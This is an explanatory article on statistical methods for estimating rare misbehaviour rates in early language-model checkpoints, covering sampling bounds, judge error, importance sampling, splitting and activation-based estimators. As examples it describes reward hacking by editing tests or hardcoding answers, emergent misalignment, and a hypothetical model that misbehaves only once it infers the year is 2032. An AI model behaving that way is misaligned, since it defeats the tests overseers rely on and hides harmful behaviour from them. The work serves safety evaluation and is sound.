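# Estimating rare behavioral propensities in early language model checkpoints from few samples

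## What is being estimated, and why early checkpoints matter

A behavioral propensity of a language model is the probability that the model shows a certain behavior, given a set of prompts and a sampling method. Developers usually measure it by sampling responses and counting how many show the behavior, which works well only for common behaviors. It works worst early in training, when a behavior that later becomes frequent may appear once in ten thousand responses, once in a million, or not at all.

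In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath report that the finished version of OLMo 2 1B, an openly released language model, complied with one harmful request in about 1 of every 100 responses. A checkpoint from early in its reinforcement-learning stage refused the same request all 50,000 times. The early checkpoint may have lacked the tendency entirely, or the tendency may have been too weak to show up in that many samples. A true compliance rate of zero would guarantee 50,000 refusals, but a rate of one in a million would still produce them 95 percent of the time. Training would have created the behavior in the first case, and made an existing behavior ten thousand times more common in the second.

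### Training, checkpoints and samples

A language model consists of a network design and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model. It can include fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs developers want and penalizes those they don't. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics or coding, the reward can come from that check. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in any of these stages, and "early" can mean early within a single stage. The early OLMo 2 checkpoint, for example,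 came 5 percent of the way into reinforcement learning, after all of pretraining.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As the network processes a text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the activation at that layer, and the last layer's activation is used to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The sampling program gives a token with logit z a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. It then draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Low temperatures favor the most likely tokens, and at temperature zero ("greedy decoding") the program always picks the most likely one. A rollout is one complete response or, when the model works with tools, one complete course of action. A judge, which may be another language model or a program with fixed rules, decides whether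 a rollout shows the behavior.

Most of the examples involve reward hacking or emergent misalignment. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how success is checked, instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a working program might alter the test that grades the program. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes the original demonstration, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model then expressed a willingness to harm people when answering questions unrelated to code. Any fine-tuning can slightly weaken a model's safety training, so Schreiber and Goldstein count only the difference between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the same model fine-tuned on secure code.

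### A probability relative to prompts and settings

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the definition for a single prompt c:

Q(c) = P[h(x; c) = 1], with the response x sampled from the model given c.

Here h is the judge's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 otherwise. The experimenter chooses the prompt, the sampling method and the judge, and changing any of them can change the number even when the weights stay the same.

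Whether a behavior can appear at all depends partly on the sampling method. Suppose only two tokens can begin a response, and at temperature 1 the one leading to refusal has a probability of 99 percent and the one leading to compliance has 1 percent. At temperature 0.7, the chance of compliance falls to about 1 in 700. Many experimenters also apply a "top-p" cutoff, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up a set share of the probability. With a cutoff of 95 percent, the chance of compliance is exactly zero, and no number of samples will reveal it. Goodfire sampled OLMo 2 at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95, so the early checkpoint's tendency could have been strictly absent under those settings and present under plain sampling at temperature 1.

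Real models are less tidy than this, but the dependence is easy to observe. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the prompts changed category (refusal, partial answer, compliance) at least once across the 20 configurations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share that changed when only the seed varied rose from 5.1 percent at temperature zero to 23.6 percent at temperature 1. But compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent, so higher temperatures do not always increase misbehavior. This is possibly because they yield less coherent answers that never engage with the request.

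Judge models also disagree. When two of them classified the same responses from Llama 3.1 8B, 32 percent of prompts changed category according to one and 27.3 percent according to the other. A discrepancy of that size is tolerable when the rate being estimated is a quarter, but much more serious when the true rate is one in ten thousand. At that rate, a judge that wrongly flags one in a thousand responses without the behavior will produce ten false positives for every real case.

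*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) treats the probability of a behavior as a property of the model together with the distribution of prompts. It generates prompts by a fixed random procedure so that models can be compared on equal terms, and it warns against reading the results as rates in actual use. CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, notes in its textbook that small changes in wording can shift a model's answers so much that an evaluator measures the model's response to that particular prompt. Prompts, settings and judge therefore have to stay the same from one checkpoint to the next; otherwise, a change in the rate is weak evidence about the effect of training.

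### What a model does and what it could do

A propensity differs from a capability, which is what the model could do if someone asked it to and it tried. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models, lists the two as separate sources of risk. It classes the ability to deceive people as a capability and a tendency to use abilities in harmful ways as a propensity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

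The two are hard to measure separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) argues that common evaluations mix them whenever the test situations vary in difficulty, and that a single summary rate depends on the benchmark's mix of situations. The paper instead treats a propensity as a hidden position on a scale, such as risk aversion, and infers it from a model's successes and failures on many tasks. This is a more ambitious notion than a probability because, if the method works, the estimate carries over to new tasks. In the paper's experiments, estimates from one benchmark did predict behavior on others. Methods for very rare behaviors rely on probabilities because anyone with enough samples can check them by counting.

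Early checkpoints make it harder to tell a lack of inclination from a lack of ability. A model that never hacks its reward may have no inclination to do so, or it may be unable to write a hack that works. A partial remedy is to instruct the checkpoint to perform the behavior and see whether it succeeds. If it fails, a rate of zero under ordinary prompts provides no information about inclination. *PropensityBench*, a benchmark of what models would do if they had dangerous capabilities, warns of the opposite case, in which a model already inclined to misuse such capabilities might quickly gain them.

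### Share of prompts and share of responses

Papers on rare behavior report two different quantities under similar names. One is the share of prompts that trigger the behavior. The other is the chance that a fixed prompt triggers it when the model answers that prompt repeatedly.

Two models can have the same average failure rate across prompts but very different rates on individual prompts. For example, model A might always misbehave on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest, while model B misbehaves with probability 1 in 10,000 on every prompt. If we sample one response to each of 10,000 fresh prompts, each model has about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once. If we instead sample 10,000 responses to a single ordinary prompt, model B's chance is still about 63 percent, but model A will almost certainly never fail, because the prompt is almost certainly not one of its triggers.

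To forecast failures in deployments far larger than any test, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define four quantities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the behavior, written Q(c) above. The behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of one half, it is one in ten thousand for Model A and zero for Model B. The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n prompts. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once, or 1 − (1 − Q(c₁)) × … × (1 − Q(cₙ)).

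Actual models behave a good deal like Model B. Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and first drew one greedy response to each. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. They then drew 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1, and the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 74 percent. For many of those requests, only a handful of the 10,000 responses may have been harmful, so 74 percent is not the rate at which the model gives harmful answers. The single-response test was also a poor guide to how models compare. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6 percent rate on that test, but with 10,000 responses per request its share was 63.9 percent, ten points below Llama's. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a smaller result of the same kind, in which a Gemma model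 gave some harmful responses to identical prompts at every temperature tried.

What an experiment on checkpoints can find depends on the quantity it estimates. Eshra and colleagues use greedy decoding, which gives one response per prompt, so the only randomness is in which prompts are drawn. Goodfire's OLMo 2 case uses a single prompt, so the only randomness is in sampling the responses. A propensity can grow during training because more prompts trigger the behavior or because the same prompts trigger it more often. An experiment that varies only the prompts or only the sampled responses will miss the other kind of growth.

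### Looking back and looking ahead

In retrospective estimation, the researcher starts from a late model known to misbehave and tries to find out how far back in training the tendency goes. The researcher already has a behavior to look for, a judge tuned to recognize it, and prompts on which it occurs. The target model is the one whose propensity is being estimated, here the early checkpoint. Naive sampling means drawing rollouts from the target and counting how many show the behavior. If none do, the researcher can use importance sampling, which draws samples from a proposal model that shows the behavior more often and weights each sample by how much more or less likely it is under the target than under the proposal. A misbehaving late model is one possible starting point for building a proposal.

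However, the researcher picks the behavior because it grew. Many other faint tendencies may have been present in the same early checkpoint and faded, so finding an early trace of the one that grew is little evidence of how often such traces grow. The early and later behaviors also may not be the same. EleutherAI, a research group, trained a model to cheat on programming problems and found, across successive checkpoints, that the first exploits looked accidental and only later ones looked deliberate. A judge that checks only the outcome counts both as the same behavior.

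Prospective estimation is done at an early checkpoint, before anyone knows how the final model will behave. EleutherAI asked whether one can detect a rising propensity to hack "before we observe any actual hacking". Its experiments still fixed the kinds of exploit in advance, and the group concedes that precisely estimating one class of hacks could mean missing others with higher probability. There is no obvious limit to the ways a model might come to misbehave, and a developer can estimate the propensity for only a few of them.

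Some methods try to find the behavior before anyone measures it. Goodfire's technique exaggerates how training changed a model, then samples from the exaggerated model. Goodfire presents it as a detector and says it would overestimate how common a behavior is. *Hodoscope* (2026) covers searching records of AI agents' actions for faults that nobody has described in advance, and scores a search by how much a reviewer must read before finding a confirmed case. Such a search can help only if the records contain a case, and most collections will not if the behavior occurs once in a million rollouts. Signals inside the network might avoid this problem. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), one internal feature became active when 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, though evaluations did not yet show misalignment. That signal is early in the sense that it appears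 with a small share of bad data, not that it appears early in training.

### What depends on the answer

If misaligned tendencies appear while models are still weak, researchers can study them in systems that cannot yet do much damage, and not finding them early is evidence of safety. Not finding them early provides almost no such evidence if the tendencies appear only when models become able to act on them.

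Reinforcement learning gives another reason to estimate the actual rate, because training can directly reward a hack only if the model produces one. EleutherAI concludes that a training run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker if the hack rate is many orders of magnitude below one in the total number of completions. At a rate of one in a billion, for example, a run of a million completions would contain 0.001 hacks on average. This argument assumes that the rate stays constant until the first hack, but training on other things may raise it before then. The argument also does not cover emergent misalignment from supervised fine-tuning, as in the insecure-code experiments, because there the model learns from given examples rather than its own rollouts.

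The other practical question is whether a developer could stop or change a run in time. Schreiber and Goldstein found some encouraging evidence. They fine-tuned open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, saved eight checkpoints along the way, and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that ended misaligned, that checkpoint had already learned at least 90 percent of the task. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, it came at step 8. A developer who tests every checkpoint can go back to the last one that passed without needing a forecast. But the study tested only 720 responses per model, too few to exclude a misalignment rate of one in ten thousand, and going back wastes little compute only when runs are short.

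Advance warning has been harder to get. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), an automatic monitor raised an alarm when it predicted that misalignment had crossed 6 percent. In the 24 fine-tuning runs with both an alarm and a real crossing, the alarm came 0.4 steps early on average. It came before the crossing in four runs, at the same checkpoint in sixteen, and after it in four. This is roughly what to expect from a monitor built to recognize a rate of 6 percent. Earlier warning would require recognizing the tendency at a small fraction of that rate.

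Providers who sign the European Commission's code already agree to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that may include amounts of training compute or stages of development. These evaluations need not meet the code's standards for a full assessment. An evaluation that sampled a few hundred responses would usually miss a behavior that occurs once in ten thousand responses.

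## What statistical theory says a small sample can show

If a behavior occurs in a share Q of a model's responses, then n independent responses will all lack it with probability (1 − Q)ⁿ. A sample in which the behavior never appears therefore rules out large values of Q, because a large Q would almost certainly have produced it at least once. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of Q at which such a sample would have a 5 percent chance of occurring. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

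If a behavior never appears in 300 responses, its rate could still be about 1 percent, and after 1,000 such responses it could still be about 0.3 percent. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives 299 as the exact number of consecutive responses without the behavior needed to support a claim that its rate is below 1 percent. All 50,000 responses Goodfire sampled from the early OLMo 2 checkpoint were refusals, which puts its compliance rate below about 1 in 17,000 under Goodfire's sampling settings. The finished model complied about once in 100 responses, so training raised the rate more than a hundredfold.

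A sample with no hits offers little beyond the upper limit. The observed rate is zero, and so is its standard error under the textbook formula. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods*, a 2025 review, describes a common software rule that relies on this formula, drawing 30 trials and then continuing until the confidence interval is narrow enough. When the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the first 30 trials contain no hits 97 percent of the time, and the rule stops immediately with a zero-width interval at zero. Some estimators avoid this by adding half a hit to the count, but then 1,000 trials with no hits give an estimate of about 1 in 2,000 whether the true rate is one in ten thousand or one in a billion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) notes that the plain average of n samples is almost always zero when the true probability is well below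 1/n, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

### Measuring a rate and comparing two checkpoints

Once hits appear, the precision of the measured rate depends on how many there are. Its standard error, as a fraction of the true rate Q, is √((1 − Q)/(nQ)), or about 1/√(nQ) for rare behaviors, where nQ is the expected number of hits in n responses. Reducing this relative error to 30 percent takes about 11 hits, or about 110,000 responses at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The estimate is then within 30 percent of the true rate only about two times in three. Raising that to 95 percent of the time takes about 43 hits, or 430,000 responses.

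Comparing checkpoints is even harder. Suppose a behavior's rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 between two checkpoints, and a developer samples 1,000 responses at each. The later sample contains no instances of the behavior 37 percent of the time, so the developer will often miss a tenfold increase. If the later sample contains one hit and the earlier one none, the developer has no real evidence of a rise, because with equal rates a single hit would fall in the later sample half the time. With no hits in the earlier sample, the later one needs at least five before the probability that they would all fall there by chance drops below 5 percent. At the later rate, getting five hits takes about 5,000 responses on average.

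### Judges, prompts and repeated tests

These calculations assume a perfect judge. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 clean responses, and that the true rate of the behavior is 1 in 100,000. In a million responses, the judge would flag about 10 real cases and 1,000 false ones, so 99 percent of the flagged responses would be false. If the true rate rose tenfold, the number of flags would rise by only 9 percent. Subtracting the expected false positives doesn't help much, because the developer would have to know the judge's error rate to well within 1 percent of its value. Measuring it even to 1 percent would take about 10 million responses known to be clean.

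A second reading of the flagged responses works better, since there are only about a thousand of them. But a second judge that wrongly confirms 1 percent of the false flags would leave about as many false cases as real ones. Missed cases matter less, because a judge that misses half of the real cases only halves the estimate, and the uncertainty spans several powers of ten.

The responses may also not be independent. Ten thousand responses could come from 10,000 prompts, or from 100 prompts with 100 responses each. If the aim is to estimate an average rate across prompts, the second design can give far less information. With k responses per prompt, a sample of n responses is equivalent to roughly n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two responses to the same prompt. If a model always misbehaves on a few prompts and never on the rest, ρ is 1,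 and the 10,000 responses are equivalent to only 100 independent ones. A sample with no misbehavior is then consistent with a rate as high as 3 percent, compared with 0.03 percent if all 10,000 responses were independent. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 responses are equivalent to only about 900 independent ones.

Testing many behaviors at many checkpoints makes false alarms more likely. If 20 behaviors each have a constant rate of 1 in 10,000, and a developer samples 1,000 responses at each of 10 checkpoints, on average about 11 of the behaviors will show their first hit at the second checkpoint or later. Each of these will look as though training had just produced it, although its rate has not changed. A developer who makes 200 comparisons and wants at most a 5 percent chance of any false alarm needs 12 hits against none, instead of the five that are enough for a single comparison.

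Upper limits need a similar correction. When M limits must all hold at once, the standard correction replaces 3/n with ln(M/0.05)/n. For 200 limits this gives 8.3/n, a modest increase. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) start from this correction in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*. They warn against correcting only for the behaviors that failed to appear, since which behaviors those are depends on the data. They also prove that when the number of possible categories is unlimited, no useful limit fixed before seeing the data can hold in every case. Their alternative uses the observed counts and needs an assumption about how the rates add up. This matters for prospective testing, where the list of possible behaviors is open-ended.

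### Importance sampling, step by step

Importance sampling gets around the shortage of hits by sampling from a proposal model. Write p(x) for the probability that the target model gives response x, q(x) for the same probability under the proposal model, and h(x) for the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. The target's rate is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

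Q = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The last expression is an average over responses drawn from the proposal, in which each hit counts as the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The researcher samples n responses from the proposal, computes the probability of each hit under both models, adds up the hits' weights and divides by n. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals Q.

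*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that this holds only if the proposal gives nonzero probability to every response that counts as the behavior. A top-p cutoff on the proposal can break this condition by setting some of those probabilities to zero. The target's temperature and cutoff must also be included in p(x), or the estimate will describe a different way of sampling.

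Suppose the target model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 responses, the proposal model misbehaves in half of its responses, and every bad response is 5,000 times more likely under the proposal than under the target. Each bad response sampled from the proposal then has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. A hundred samples contain about 50 bad responses, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001, which matches the target's true rate. The relative error is 10 percent. Naive sampling from the target would need a million responses to reach the same relative error.

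The ideal proposal would produce only bad responses, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal Q exactly, and *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) notes that a single sample would be enough. But writing down this proposal requires dividing by Q, the unknown quantity. Real proposals fall short of it in two ways, which Yang and colleagues separate in a formula for the variance. Let r be the share of the proposal's responses that show the behavior, and let V be the variance of the weights among those hits, divided by the square of their mean. The squared relative error is

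(1 − r)/(nr) + V/(nr).

The first term is large when hits are scarce, and the second is large when their weights are uneven. In naive sampling, r equals Q and V is zero. A proposal that constantly produces misbehavior, but in the wrong proportions, has a small first term and may have a very large second one.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that under fairly general conditions the number of samples needed is about e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proposal's distribution lies from the target's distribution of bad responses. Applying this result, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, show that naive sampling needs about 1/Q samples, as one would expect. They also explain that with fewer than about e^D samples, the estimate is usually far too low, because the responses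 with the largest weights haven't appeared yet.

### Long responses and uneven weights

A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before. The weight is therefore also a product, of one ratio per token:

w(x) = [p(x₁)/q(x₁)] × [p(x₂ | x₁)/q(x₂ | x₁)] × …

Small disagreements between the two models multiply across tokens. As a rough model, suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the models typically differ by about 10 percent per token. A sample of 1,000 weighted responses would then be about as informative as 135 equally weighted ones if each response were 200 tokens long, and about 7 if each were 500. At 1,000 tokens the figure would fall below one, and a handful of responses would usually make up most of the total weight.

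One remedy, which Angell and colleagues include among their options, is to sample only the opening tokens from the proposal and the rest from the target. The ratio for every later token is then 1. This suits behaviors that depend on how a response begins, such as complying with a request instead of refusing it. It is less useful when the decisive step comes late in a long rollout.

Researchers usually summarize how uneven the weights are with an effective sample size, the number of draws from the target that would give an equally precise estimate. The common formula is (Σw)²/Σw². Ten equal weights give 10, while one weight of 100 and nine weights of 1 give 1.2. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) find that this formula rests on a chain of approximations and has several defects. It never falls below 1, so it can't be used to detect an estimator with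 infinite variance. It also doesn't depend on what the researcher is trying to estimate. Naive sampling has equal weights, so its effective sample size is n, the maximum, even if no response shows the behavior. Computing the figure only from responses that do show it fixes this problem.

### A route the proposal misses

A model can often reach the same behavior by different routes. A coding model might cheat by writing the expected answers into its program, or by editing the test. Suppose there are two routes, A and B, with these probabilities:

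| | Target model | Proposal model | Weight of each hit | Expected hits in 1,000 proposal samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 100 |
| Route B | 0.00009 | 0.000001 | 90 | 0.001 |

The true rate is 0.000091, nearly all of it from route B. A thousand samples from the proposal will contain about 100 hits by route A and, 99.9 percent of the time, none by route B. The estimate is then 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million, about 90 times too low. In the remaining 0.1 percent of cases, a single route-B hit, with its weight of 90, raises the estimate to about 0.09, roughly a thousand times too high. These rare overestimates keep the average correct, so the estimator is unbiased even though almost every experiment underestimates the rate.

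The data show no sign of the error. There are many hits, all with the same weight, so their effective sample size is 100 and the apparent relative error is under 10 percent. Repeating the experiment ten times would almost always give ten similar answers. The weights of all responses, hits or not, should average 1, but missing route B lowers that average by only 0.00009, far less than the sampling noise. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula, this proposal needs about 830,000 samples, while naive sampling would need about 11,000.

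Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, describe the same failure in general terms. With too few samples, a poorly chosen proposal gives a good estimate of the probability of only part of the event of interest. Here, that part is misbehavior by route A. Better diagnostics don't solve the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a test based on the sample variance will probably be passed by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, not on how hard the problem is. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total, but they also construct a case where this check fails because half the target's probability is on one outcome that the proposal almost never produces. Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, ran an experiment with five proposals and a target distribution that had five separate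 peaks. The effective sample size was 79 percent of the actual one with one proposal on each peak, and still 73 percent with all five on the same peak. Their own measure, which counts proposals that don't overlap, fell from five to one. It can show that proposals duplicate each other, but not that they all miss a route.

Missing a route is not always serious. If the target's probabilities for A and B were swapped, the estimate would be only about 1 percent too low. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows that for a broad class of problems, a proposal aimed only at the most likely region is good enough at moderate sample sizes. In those problems, however, researchers can identify that region mathematically. Nobody has a comparable way to find a language model's most common route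 to a behavior. A proposal built from a late, misbehaving model will favor that model's routes, but an early checkpoint may mostly take others.

Drawing half of the responses from the target itself caps every weight at 2, so a route-B hit would make the estimate about 20 times too high instead of a thousand times. But 1,000 samples would still miss route B about 96 percent of the time. For routes the proposal rarely or never produces, the only upper limit that needs no further assumption is the one from naive sampling, about 3 divided by the number of target responses.

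High estimates are more trustworthy than low ones. An unbiased estimate that can't be negative exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5 percent of the time. A researcher can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is at least one-twentieth of the estimate, even if the proposal distribution is poor. This makes importance sampling much better suited to showing that an early checkpoint already had a tendency than to showing that it had none.

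The lower bound applies to the rate at which the judge flags responses, though, and false flags can inflate the estimate badly. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the proposal misbehaves in half of its responses, a real hit has a weight of about 0.00002 and an ordinary response has a weight of about 2. Wrongly flagging one ordinary response in a sample of 1,000 then adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is 200 times the true rate. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, at least one such error would occur in about four samples out of ten. Reading every flagged response with an unusually large weight is an easy precaution.

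### Splitting a rare event into steps

Another approach, which needs no reweighting, works when a behavior can happen only after certain earlier steps. The behavior's probability is then the product of the probability of the first step, the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose a coding model cheats only if it opens the test file, then edits it, then submits the result, and that each step occurs in 1 percent of the rollouts that reach it. Cheating then occurs once in a million rollouts. To estimate that rate, a researcher samples 1,000 rollouts and keeps the ten or so that open the file. The researcher then restarts the model from those points until there are 1,000 continuations, keeps the ones that edit the file, and does the same for the last step.

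With 3,000 partial rollouts in total, each of the three factors has a relative error of about 31 percent, and their product has a relative error of about 55 percent. Naive sampling would need over 3 million complete rollouts to match that. The real error is somewhat larger, because the continuations at the later stages descend from only about ten earlier rollouts and so resemble each other. The steps also have to cover every route to the behavior. If the model can cheat without opening the test file, splitting will miss those cases as completely as a bad proposal would.

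The main difficulty with splitting is choosing the steps. Webb and colleagues, whose work Yang and colleagues discuss, applied splitting to image-recognition networks, where they defined the steps by gradually raising the threshold on a numerical safety score. Text seldom comes with such a score. The perfect score would be the probability that an unfinished response will end in the behavior, but computing it requires summing over every possible continuation, and its value before the first token is Q itself. Splitting also doesn't help when the whole behavior depends on one very unlikely token, because the last factor is then as small as the original probability.

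## Tests on rare single tokens whose true probability is known

To check an estimate of a one-in-a-billion rate, researchers need to know the true rate, which nobody knows for behaviors such as deception. In 2024, Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center therefore studied a simpler problem, how often a random input makes a very small language model output one particular token, such as "tree". The models were small enough to run on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, so Wu and Hilton could find the true probability by counting. They then gave several estimation methods far less compute and compared the estimates with the count.

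### The benchmark

The models had one, two and four layers. Their inputs came from eight random sources, each of which generates tokens independently. One source produces strings of hexadecimal digits, another random English words, and another scraps of Python code ending in a colon. For each model and source, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness is in the inputs, and a token's probability is the share of inputs for which the model outputs it.

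Each method could use the equivalent of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, naive sampling would find an average of 0.66 hits for the most common targets and 0.00007 for the rarest. The reference counts are also small for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), who reused the benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, calculated that a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives its "true" probability a relative error of 48 percent.

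Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and 1.4 for one ten times too high. For errors of a factor of 1,000, it is 992 if the estimate is too low and 5.9 if it is too high. Some of the methods often returned zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every estimate x to axᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c to fit the known probabilities of other tokens.

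### Searching for inputs

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the inputs. They draw inputs that favor the target token, then reweight the hits. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each token at each position separately. It uses gradients to approximate how much each token would raise the target's logit at each position, and gives higher probability to tokens that would raise it. ITGIS misses effects that depend on a combination of tokens, such as a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens match.

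Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can capture such combinations because it scores whole inputs. It moves between inputs by replacing one token at a time, and over a long walk it more often visits inputs that give the target a higher logit.

Both methods have a temperature setting that controls how strongly they favor the target. Favoring it more strongly produces more hits but makes the weights more uneven, as Hilton explains in *Low probability estimation* (2025), a talk on this research.

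### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods run the model on ordinary random inputs and extrapolate from what happens inside it. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), the simple baseline, records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input. It fits a normal distribution to these gaps and calculates the probability that the gap is zero. If the target is 12 points behind on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4, closing the gap takes a deviation of five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. With a standard deviation of 2.6, the probability would be about 1 in 500,000. Small errors in the fitted curve therefore cause large errors in the tail, where real logits don't follow a normal distribution closely. Hilton says that his team first tried to model the logits as Gaussian and found that the tails didn't match the body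 of the distribution.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the observed activations instead of replacing them with a fitted curve. The activations come from the last layer, and each is a list of 512 numbers from which the model computes its logits. QLD splits each activation into two parts, a and b, that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines each a with every b, which gives n² combinations from n activations, and counts how many would make the model output the target.

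Here is a small example with four inputs, in which each part is a single number and the model outputs the target whenever the sum is at least 5:

| Input | Part a | Part b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

None of the four inputs produces the target, so naive sampling estimates its probability as zero. Among the 16 combinations, the a from input 1 and the b from input 2 add up to 6. No other combination exceeds 3, so QLD's estimate is 1/16.

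In the real method, a varies along one direction and b covers the remaining 511. QLD first "whitens" the activations, which means changing coordinates so that the new coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated. It then finds the shortest vector in these coordinates that makes the model output the target, and uses its direction for a. 65,536 activations give 2³² combinations of a and b, the same as the number of inputs used for the reference count, but QLD doesn't have to check them one by one. For a given b, the values of a that make the target score higher than every other token form a single interval. After sorting the a values, QLD can quickly count how many fall inside it.

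QLD helps most when the target needs a and b to be about equally unusual. Suppose each part is extreme enough in 1 of 1,000 inputs, so that the target appears once in a million inputs if the parts are independent. A sample of 65,536 will contain about 66 suitable values of each part, which form over 4,000 successful combinations. If instead b hardly matters and a needs a value that occurs once in a million inputs, the sample will lack such a value 94 percent of the time, and recombining will help no more than naive sampling.

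QLD also assumes that the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 makes both parts large, each with a random sign. The parts are uncorrelated, and both are large and positive in 1 input out of 4,000. QLD multiplies their separate probabilities of being large and positive, 1 in 2,000 each, and estimates 1 in 4 million. QLD can also overestimate the probability. If no input makes both parts large, the true probability may be zero while QLD's estimate is positive. A larger sample doesn't remove these errors.

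### Why the losing methods still attract interest

Under Wu and Hilton's scoring, the two importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, both beat QLD, which beat GLD. GLD was barely better than using the best single estimate for every token. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Results varied a lot between input sources.

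Unlike activation methods, importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the target. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* illustrates this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so no search will find an input that produces a chosen output. But we can still estimate that output's probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the function as random.

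Hilton's more worrying example is a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on news articles, but the model might detect other details that don't fit. They could instead randomize many details at once and look inside the model. If three neurons each detect one detail, and the model misbehaves when all three fire, the testers can estimate how often that happens without producing a convincing article.

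The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a similar calculation, in which a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together. If each is active on 1 input in 100, multiplying their probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰, but this assumes the features are independent. If the same inputs activate all 20, the true probability is 1 in 100.

The advantage matters most for forecasting, since a researcher who works backward from a misbehaving late model already has examples of the behavior.

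### Estimates without any samples

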